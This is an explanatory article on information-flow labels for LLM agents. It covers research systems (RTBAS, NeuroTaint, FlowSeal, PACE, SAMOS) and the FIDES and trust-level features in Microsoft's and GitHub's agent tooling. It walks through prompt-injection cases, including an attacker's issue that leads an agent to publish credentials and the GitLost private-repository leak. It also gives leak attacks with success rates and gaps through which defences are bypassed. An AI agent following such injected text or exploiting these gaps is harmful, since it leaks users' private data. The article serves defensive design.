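*Flowsh*, a command-line shell for agents, tracks influence conservatively by joining the labels of every input that may have influenced an output. Each file has a single label that persists across sessions, so one secret line makes the whole file secret in later sessions too. This is safe, but it quickly leads to label creep, where more and more data ends up with restrictive labels.

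Selective tracking joins only the labels of the inputs that seem to have influenced the output. This lets the agent do more, but it may miss an input that did have an influence.

Suppose a ferry company's agent reads a public timetable, a public fare list and a secret plan to close a route next spring. In a short description of the route for the public website, the agent writes that ferries leave twice a day and that an adult ticket costs £12.

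| Tracking | Inputs counted | Label of the description | May the agent publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | all three | public ⊕ public ⊕ secret = secret | no |
| Selective | timetable and fare list | public ⊕ public = public | yes |

The selective label can be wrong even though every fact in the description comes from a public document. If the fare list also advertises season tickets for next year, and the model left them out because it had read the plan, someone who compares the description with the fare list might wonder why the tickets are missing. A tracker that looks only for copied or paraphrased text would miss the plan's influence, because the description contains no words from the plan.

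### Writing the answer again from fewer inputs

One way to deal with such omissions is to remove the secret document and have the model write the description again. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed an early version of this. It takes a prompt and a set of labeled documents, and works in four steps:

1. The model answers using all the documents.
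2. The software removes the documents above some less restrictive label and measures how well the remaining ones account for that answer.
3. If they account for it nearly as well, the software accepts the less restrictive label.
4. The model writes a new answer from only the remaining documents, and the software releases that one.

The measure in step 2 is perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text surprising. If y is the original answer, C is the full set of documents and C′ is the reduced set, the software accepts the smaller set when

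perplexity(y given C′) − perplexity(y given C) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. The software tests one reduced set per possible label instead of every combination of documents, which saves a lot of work. In the ferry example it needs to test only one, the two public documents.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on made-up personal details, news articles and agent conversations. It found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases on every dataset. They also compared it with a simpler method that prompts the model to predict the label. On the agent conversations, their method's label was less restrictive than the simpler method's in more than 85% of cases.

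Step 4 makes the method much safer than the estimate alone. If the software wrongly classifies the closure plan as irrelevant, the model still writes the published description without the plan in its input. The description may be worse, but it can't contain anything from the plan. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* notes that FIDES could use this method but omits it for simplicity.

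*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to each step an agent takes. It divides the agent's history into labeled regions and uses a "screener" to estimate which regions the next step needs. It then masks the other regions and combines only the labels of those that remain. If the resulting tool call breaks the policy, RTBAS asks the user.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One prompts a second language model to identify which regions of the input matter. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much harder the output would be to predict without a given piece of the input. Commercial models don't expose these scores, so the team computed them with a small open model, OPT-125m.

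The scores, which range from 0 to 1, help distinguish data that a tool call depended on from unrelated data, but not reliably. A cut-off at 0.2 would have excluded 74% to 86% of the unrelated data, but it would also have missed 14% of the real dependencies for a GPT-4o agent and 44% for a Claude agent. This helps explain why RTBAS trains a network to interpret the scores.

On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy, and task success under attack fell by less than 2%. Zhong and colleagues also tested accidental leaks of private data. RTBAS protected the data as well as an ideal screener given the right answers, and on all but one task it ran the same tool calls without confirmation as the screener did.

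Screening takes one extra model call per step. Zhong and colleagues count 16 to 64 extra calls for Siddiqui and colleagues' method when there are four to six label levels. As with that method, a region that the screener wrongly masks can't leak into the next step, because the model doesn't receive it. An attacker's text might cause the screener to keep it, but the text would also keep its untrusted label.

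### Looking for influence after the run

NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, doesn't change what the model reads. It examines the log of a finished run and looks for untrusted data that reached a sink. It first builds a graph of the tool calls and memory operations, including those from earlier sessions, to find which sources could have reached each sink. It then compares the text, looking for:

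- a unique marker that it had added to the source
- shared wording
- similar meaning, in the whole source or in parts of it

If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the source. This test can detect influence on the choice of action, which comparing text can't. But the model only predicts what the agent would have done, and it also supplies its own confidence score.

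The researchers built a benchmark of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. Source data should influence the sink in half of the scenarios, while the rest contain a source and a sink that are unconnected. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model. The researchers ran each scenario five times and took the majority result. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the baseline |
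|---|---|---|---|
| Source text copied or partly reused | 75 | 75 | 51 |
| Source text rewritten over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Data carried across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source affects only the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other real flows | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| No flow, but output on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| No flow, and output the model could write from general knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |
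| No flow, other | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint caught 187 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. It flagged all 14 cases in which the output only shared a topic with the source, so it can't reliably distinguish a shared topic from a real flow. That is a serious weakness for office work, where most of the documents an agent reads for a task share a topic.

The baseline's 92 missed flows are poor evidence against conservative tracking, because it looked for known paths between tools instead of joining the labels of everything in the context. It also flagged nothing on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses. A tracker that joined every label and kept the labels in storage would probably have caught nearly all the real flows, but also flagged most of the harmless runs.

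False alarms would also matter more in practice, because real leaks are much rarer than in the benchmark. If one run in a thousand contained a real flow and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 runs would produce about 9 correct alarms and 800 false ones. A second check could help. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios for unsafe actions, it dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also 8 of the real flows.

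The audit adds about a quarter of a second per unit of the agent's work, and each question to the language model uses about 457 tokens. Because the audit happens after the run, it can find leaks but can't prevent them. It is most useful for learning which workflows leak and, when something has gone wrong, for finding what an agent exposed.

### Checking influence before release

FlowSeal, introduced in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), makes its estimate just before data leaves. It is designed for a personal agent that holds someone's private records and answers requests from other people. FlowSeal treats anything the agent writes after reading a private record as private, but it allows exceptions. When the agent tries to send or share something with a person who has no permission, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the relevant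 records and labels it "safe" or "blocked".

Ordinary code decides when to call this checker, so an attacker can't avoid the check by misleading the agent. The checker also doesn't receive the conversation in which the attacker made the request. But it does receive the proposed text, which the attacker may have influenced.

Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal on 105 scenarios, three times each, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.2. In their three new attacks, private facts leaked through a shared page, through the agent's choice of which entries to delete, or through a different channel from the one that carried the request. These attacks extracted 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the private items, respectively, against a detailed set of written privacy rules, and 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2% against FlowSeal. The highest rate in any FlowSeal test was 3.3%.

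The researchers also replaced the checker with one that always gave the same answer. The leak rates here are for the shared-page attack:

| Checker | Private items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

With the checker always blocking, FlowSeal is close to purely conservative tracking, and the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks, even though they didn't require any private information. The result is extreme because the owners of the data ignored every request for consent in these tests. Still, almost all of FlowSeal's usefulness depended on the checker's estimate. (The leak rate was slightly higher with everything blocked than with the normal checker, so differences of that size are probably noise.)

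The checker fails mainly by missing private facts that the agent has rephrased or placed inside longer sentences. It can also block harmless messages that mention a record without revealing its contents. In a separate test where the owner would agree to share the data if asked, the agent shared only 32.7% of it, compared with 61% to 67% under three sets of written rules. Shim and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the agent asking for consent less often.

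A run with FlowSeal cost about 11 cents, compared with 9 cents without a defence, and took 37% longer. Much of the delay came from the agent rewriting messages that the checker had blocked. Each rewrite also gives an imperfect checker another chance to make a mistake.

### Tracking values and checking authority

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also acts just before a tool call, but it tracks particular values instead of using a model to judge meaning. It records where each value came from and compares the value with the arguments of later calls. If a path leads from a protected or untrusted value to an unsafe action, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to cut the path, which usually means blocking the call. It separately checks whether the user's request authorised the action.

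Matching values is fast and predictable, but it misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments. Short, common values cause false positives because they match harmless text by coincidence. The graph also misses anything a tool reads or sends without declaring it.

Li and colleagues ran PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. In AgentDojo's most successful group of attacks, PACE cut the attack success rate from 48% to 0% with Qwen, from 99.8% to 5.1% with DeepSeek and from 100% to 8.1% with GPT. Across the full benchmarks, task success fell by at most 2.9 percentage points. In an adaptive test, an automated attacker succeeded on none of 30 goals with PACE and on 21 without it. With so few goals, the attacker's true success rate with PACE could still be as high as 11%.

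These results seem to show that tracking values works very well, but a test of the separate parts, on a smaller set of tasks with Qwen, suggests otherwise:

| Version | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Tracking only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Authority check only | 0% | 64.6% | 36.7% |
| All parts | 0% | 67.2% | 33.3% |

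Tracking alone stopped the attacks by blocking most of the agent's work, while the authority check stopped them and allowed far more of that work. In the version of PACE that Li and colleagues tested, a call that passed the authority check could go ahead even if the tracker had blocked it. This made PACE usable, but it also meant that protected data could still influence an action after the tracker had detected the connection. The results therefore support checking what the user authorised more than they support estimating which inputs influenced an output.

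### The guarantee that an estimate gives up

A strict guarantee limits the difference that any secret could make. If s₁ and s₂ are two possible secrets and y is what an outsider sees, the guarantee is

d(P(y given s₁), P(y given s₂)) ≤ δ for every s₁ and s₂

Here d is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any set of outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Setting δ to 0 gives noninterference.

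Conservative tracking gives δ = 0 for a single output that it labels public, if the input labels are correct. It labels an output public only if the context contained no secrets, so no secret could have affected that output. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states a similar guarantee for whole agent programs, using probabilities because models are random. This guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider can learn from whether the program finishes, and it is weaker if the software ignores how secrets affect the choice of action.

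An estimate of influence does not give a value for δ, because δ is a limit on the worst case. NeuroTaint or FlowSeal's checker may find that one secret had little visible effect on one output, but a different secret might have had a large effect. Similarly, a measured leak rate of 2% does not mean that δ is 0.02, because the leak rate is an average over the test cases and an attacker will look for the worst case.

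Shim and colleagues prove that private content can't reach an outsider under FlowSeal unless the checker wrongly marks it as safe. The proof is useful because it shows where the remaining risk lies, but it doesn't estimate how often the checker is wrong. Li and colleagues say that PACE doesn't establish noninterference, and they prove no limit for any δ.

*GIF* (2026) tries to recover part of the guarantee by measuring how much an input influences the output. It makes small changes to the model's internal representation of the input and measures how far the output probabilities shift. This is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but it describes only small changes around the text the model actually read, whereas the strict guarantee has to cover every possible secret.

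Siddiqui and colleagues' method and RTBAS leak less because the model writes the released text without the removed data, so the text can't contain the secret. But the decision to remove the secret may still depend on it. In the ferry example, the software might publish a description if the third document is a routine staffing memo but keep it secret if the document is a closure plan that strongly affected the first draft. An outsider who sees whether a description appears could learn up to one bit. These methods therefore protect against explicit flows but not all implicit ones, roughly the same compromise as FIDES.

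### Whether a usable estimate is better than a strict rule

The best argument for estimates is that people switch off controls that stop them from working. Zhong and colleagues warn that constant requests for confirmation can make users give up on a system. FlowSeal completed no ordinary tasks when its checker always blocked, and few companies would keep using an agent with that control on.

A simple comparison shows when the argument holds. Suppose people leave a strict control on for a share q of their work, and it stops every leak during that time. An approximate control that stays on all the time but misses a share m of leaks does better when

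1 − m > q

If the approximate control misses 5% of leaks, the strict one is better only if people leave it on for more than 95% of their work. That seems unlikely if it interrupts them frequently, given how often Claude Code users turn off permission prompts.

The comparison works well for accidents, where m stays about the same from week to week, but much less well for an attacker, who can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. The low leak rates for these systems come mostly from fixed tests, and earlier defences against prompt injection also did well until researchers adapted their attacks to them.

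The choice also depends on what happens when the estimate is wrong. Removing too much data before the model rewrites its answer makes the answer worse, whereas wrongly approving a finished message leaks the secret. A company should therefore prefer removing data to approving text that the model wrote after reading it. For routine files, it may be acceptable to miss an occasional leak if the agent is one that people will use. For a takeover plan or a patient's diagnosis, which a single sentence can reveal, it makes more sense to keep the conservative label and have a person decide what to release.

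## Putting labels on real tools

FIDES, RTBAS and FlowSeal depend on labels that someone has to supply. In a benchmark, researchers label a limited set of tools whose contents they already know. A company has to label its own mail, files and chats, and keep the labels correct as people add tools and change who may read what. In 2026, Microsoft and GitHub released software for this, much of it still experimental.

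### FIDES in Microsoft's products

Microsoft Agent Framework is a toolkit for building agents. Its main Python package has included FIDES since May as an experimental feature that developers can turn on, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Developers label each data source and state which labels each sensitive tool accepts.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts issues in a public repository. It can read issues and files, post comments and edit files. Suppose an attacker's issue persuades it to open a file of credentials and publish the contents:

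| Step | Label of the data or rule for the tool | Context afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public | allowed |
| Read the credentials | trusted, private | untrusted, private | allowed |
| Post a comment | accepts only public data | unchanged | refused |
| Edit a file | accepts only trusted data | unchanged | refused |

The developer can have the software block a refused call outright or ask a person about it.

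Microsoft also worked with GitHub on two other products, including GitHub's MCP server, which can now attach labels to the content it returns. It labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. The labels are optional, and they only provide protection if the agent's software checks them.

Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, can do that checking if the user turns on an experimental setting. It keeps one label for the whole context and applies built-in policies to some of the GitHub server's tools. Microsoft said it did not yet cover the rest of them or any other server's tools, so a developer who also connects a chat service or a database gets no such checks on the tools for either.

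### GitHub's trust levels

GitHub Agentic Workflows has gone further with integrity than with confidentiality. Its integrity filter gives each item on GitHub one of five levels, based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | accepted pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | content from the project's owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
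| Unapproved | content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | content from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | content from users the maintainers have blocked |

The workflow's author sets the minimum level an item must have for the agent to see it. GitHub suggests "merged" or "approved" for agents that change code, and "unapproved" for agents that sort community issues. An agent that looks for spam has to see everything, so GitHub advises against applying its output without review. The filter logs each item it removes, so a maintainer can start with a strict setting and check what the agent is missing.

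Public repositories default to "approved". That setting should have hidden a stranger's issue from the agent in GitLost, yet Levi describes the attacker as an outsider. Noma ran the test in its own repositories, so whoever opened the issue may have counted as a member.

The filter is part of a larger design with a secrecy label and an integrity label, each of them a set of tags. If S stands for secrecy and I for integrity, the rules that GitHub Next gives are:

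read only if S(data) ⊆ S(agent) and I(data) ⊇ I(agent)

write only if S(agent) ⊆ S(destination) and I(agent) ⊇ I(destination)

An agent cleared to read the private repository "web-app" has that repository's secrecy tag. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so the write rule would stop the agent from posting there.

The working system enforced this design's integrity rule on reads but not its secrecy rule on writes, the rule GitLost broke. GitHub Next said the system "currently tracks (but does not control) secrecy flows".

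### What changed in July

By 12 July 2026, GitHub had closed part of this gap by changing a default in the gateway that fetches data for the agent. When a workflow runs in a public repository, the gateway now lets the agent read only public repositories, according to GitHub's *MCP Gateway* documentation. Earlier GitHub documentation gives the default as every repository that the workflow's token can reach.

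GitLost's workflow ran in a public repository, so this default would have kept the agent from opening the private README. It works without having to track labels, as does a limit of one repository per run.

The gateway also checks whether tools write to public or private destinations. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged on 12 July, lets a workflow's author opt out of both protections at once, or exempt particular servers from the second. The compiler's strict mode rejects the general opt-out but accepts a list of exempt servers. Some teams need the exemptions for legitimate private-to-public flows, such as publishing release notes from a private project.

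Private repositories with different members are still a problem. An agent working in an engineering repository could read a finance repository, if its token allowed, and post what it found to the engineering one. A check that only separates public from private would not block this, because both repositories are private.

GitHub's tags can name individual repositories, but the settings often discard that detail. GitHub derives the rule for a write tool from what the agent may read. If the agent may read all of an organisation's repositories, they share one tag, so the rule doesn't distinguish finance repositories from engineering ones. If the agent may read everything its token reaches, the rule allows all writes.

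### Reader lists for email

A label that lists the permitted readers can show who may see the data, which the label "private" cannot. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about sales but isn't entitled to see the figures yet.

Each email's readers are the people who sent or received it. Once the agent has opened both, only someone on both lists may read what it writes:

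{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without approval, although nobody has attacked it. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be different:

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

The reply could then go to Marco automatically. Priya could not receive it, because she wasn't on Marco's email.

In the original case, the agent could answer Marco without approval if it had not yet opened Priya's email. If it read the whole inbox first, it would need approval even to tell Marco that Alex is on holiday.

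For a chat message, the software also has to find out who will see it. Microsoft's sample policy for Teams, its workplace chat service, looks up the channel's current members and computes

missing = channel members − permitted readers

The software sends the message if nobody is missing or the context is trusted. Otherwise it asks the user. Looking up the members each time is much safer than relying on a saved list, but it can't account for someone who joins the channel later and reads old messages.

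### The work for each tool

The Model Context Protocol has no standard format for these labels yet. Microsoft puts them in a metadata field the protocol already provides, and software that doesn't recognise them can ignore them. A label can cover a whole result or one part of it, such as an email's body. Microsoft plans to propose a standard to the protocol's community.

Until suppliers adopt one, a company can place a gateway in front of an ordinary server and add the labels there. For each tool, somebody has to provide three things:

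- a description of the output's format, so that the software can find each part
- a Python function that works out the result's labels from the tool's arguments and output
- a policy that decides when the tool may run, either written for that tool or chosen from a built-in set

For a tool that searches email, the format has to separate the sender, recipients, date and body. The labeling function has to turn the recipients into a list of readers, including working out who belongs to "all-staff" and whether a former employee still counts. It also has to identify trusted senders. A company with forty tools needs up to 120 such pieces, and a supplier who changes a tool's output can break the function that labels it.

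Narisetty and colleagues note that a company can add Progent to an existing agent without rewriting it, but they classify FIDES as requiring changes to the agent. Microsoft's gateway reduces the work on the server side, but the agent's own software still has to carry each label from one call to the next, because a server has access only to the requests that reach it.

Microsoft also suggests a shortcut based on tools' existing descriptions. The software can label results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. It can assume that everything in a request may reappear in the result, and always ask a person to approve a destructive action. This takes hardly any work but is crude. For example, a company's public product catalogue is labelled private if the tool that reads it requires a login.

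The shortcut also relies on descriptions that may be unchecked. If a supplier wrongly marks a web search as read-only and closed-world, the software would let it run even with private search terms, which could leak data. It would also not label the results as untrusted, even though they could contain an attacker's text. The company can avoid this by accepting descriptions only from suppliers it trusts, or by writing its own.

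### Who assigns the first label

Narisetty and colleagues argue that deployments will fail at this step. Every later check depends on the first labels being right, yet none of the systems they surveyed properly specifies how to assign labels at real boundaries, for example how to tell who each part of a message came from.

Assigning trust levels is hard even for GitHub, which knows who owns each account. GitHub counts everything in a private repository as approved, so if an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private issue, the customer's words become trusted. When a maintainer merges a pull request, its code and description both move to the highest level, even if the maintainer checked the code closely and only glanced at the description.

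Labels can also be too strict. GitHub's MCP server labels everything in a public repository as untrusted, including code that only the maintainers can change. An agent that reads its own project's source would lose permission for any action that requires trusted data. The integrity filter is more accurate here because it considers the author and the review.

Attackers can also gain control of trusted accounts. Maintainers can add such an account to the blocked list, which overrides every other setting, but only after they discover the problem. Even then, the account's text can still reach setup steps that a workflow runs before the agent starts. GitHub explains that the filter for those steps applies the minimum level but not the blocked list, so the text can get through if the minimum is "none" or the account still belongs to a member.

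### Missing labels and overlooked tools

In Agent Framework, a tool that nobody has labeled counts as trusted and public. If the developer in Microsoft's example forgot to label the file-reading tool, the credentials would enter the context as public data:

(untrusted, public) ⊕ (trusted, public) = (untrusted, public)

The comment tool accepts public data, so the software would let the agent publish the credentials. The developer would see no error and might believe that FIDES was protecting the agent. Forgetting the label on an email tool would be just as bad for integrity, because a stranger's message would count as trusted.

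The strict alternative is to treat unlabeled data as untrusted and private. One call to an unlabeled weather service would then stop the agent from editing files or posting comments for the rest of the run. Developers would notice at once, which is an advantage, but some would turn FIDES off. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabeled tools should at least count as untrusted. For an agent that can spend money or publish text, the strict default seems better because a blocked task is much easier to notice than a leak.

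A system can also have the right rules but fail to apply them everywhere. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), workflows that logged in as a GitHub App had been exempt from the minimum trust level in public repositories, so untrusted content could bypass the filter. GitHub fixed this in March.

New tools raise the same problem. According to the release notes for GitHub's gateway, a developer had to add a tool that sets issue fields to both the list of write operations and the flow rules. Someone must do the same for every tool a supplier adds later. If a gateway blocked any tool it had no rule for, forgetting one would do no harm.

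### How exceptions build up

Besides approving single items with a label or an emoji, a maintainer can name trusted users and automated accounts whose content counts as approved. Naming trusted users can be useful for a contractor whose bug reports are worth reading, and approving one comment is better than lowering the minimum for everyone.

Refusals take priority over these approvals. If one maintainer gives a comment a thumbs-up and another gives it a thumbs-down, the agent does not see the comment when the minimum is set to "approved". A maintainer can also attach a refusal label to anything that needs a security review. These rules are sensible because a wrong refusal usually does less harm than a wrong approval.

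The lists can still grow without anyone reviewing the total. An organisation can keep a central list of trusted users, which GitHub combines with each workflow's own:

trusted users = workflow's list ∪ organisation's list

Adding a contractor to the central list raises that person's text to "approved" in every workflow that uses the filter, and somebody has to remember to remove the name when the contract ends. A workflow's author can't remove it from the combined list, only block the person. Central lists are worth having because they also let a security team block a stolen account everywhere at once, but trust given to a person should expire, like temporary write access.

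### Labels on whole tools

Labeling the tools instead of the data takes less work. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a system that gives each tool two labels. One marks the confidentiality of what the tool reads as high or low, and the other does the same for the places it writes to. A gateway tracks the session's confidentiality level and checks each call against it. Developers can also list the network addresses, folders and programs that a tool needs, so the gateway can restrict the rest.

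Forty tools need eighty such labels, each of them a single word, and nobody has to write functions that examine their output. The difficulty is a tool that reads both public and private data, as GitHub's file reader does. Under the usual flow rule, its label has to reflect the most secret file it can open:

| What the agent reads before commenting in public | Labels on each file | One label for the file reader | Separate readers for public and private files |
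|---|---|---|---|
| a public README | allowed | refused | allowed |
| a private README | refused | refused | refused |

Ntousakis proposes two solutions. The file reader could report how confidential each result is, which brings back labels on data. Or the developer could split the file reader into a public tool and a private one, but the model would then have to choose the right tool.

This weakness is serious for the broad-read, narrow-write scheme, because if an agent may read everything its user can read, nearly all its search and file tools can reach something secret and so need the label "high". The labels are then little help in working out what the agent has read in a particular session. Whole-tool labels work much better for tools with one narrow purpose, such as looking up salaries or public holidays.

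Ntousakis applied SAMOS to the 2025 leak through GitHub's MCP server. Once the agent has read a public issue, the gateway blocks it from opening a private repository. This stops the leak before any secret reaches the model. It would also stop an agent from checking private code to diagnose a public bug, even if the agent wrote its findings only in the private repository.

The thesis presents only this one case and no measurements, so it doesn't show how much ordinary work SAMOS would block. The two labels also cover only confidentiality, so they would not stop a stranger's email from causing a payroll change.

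### Whether labels reduce approval prompts

Microsoft argues that labels let the software ask for the user's approval only when it matters. The best evidence still comes from Kolluri and colleagues' simulated tasks, in which FIDES finished more work without approval than an agent that asked before every consequential action. With GPT-5, planning around the labels helped further. Microsoft's articles on the released software don't report how many approval prompts its users see.

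The number of prompts that labels save depends heavily on when the agent reads untrusted text. Suppose an agent makes ten sensitive writes, all of which require a trusted context. Labels save nine prompts if the agent opens a stranger's email after the ninth write, but only one if it opens the email after the first.

How much labels reduce prompts also depends on the company's current setup. They should clearly reduce prompts for an agent that asks before every write. Claude Code's Auto mode already interrupts people much less often, so adding strict labels to an agent like that could increase prompts. A firm rule might be worth the extra prompts, but the company would have to expect some approval fatigue.

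Labels can make each prompt more useful by letting the software show where the data came from and who would newly see it. The released versions make limited use of this. Agent Framework's prompt names the tool and the label that caused the refusal. The sample policy for Teams lists the people who would gain access, but by ID number, so Alex would have to work out which number was Marco.
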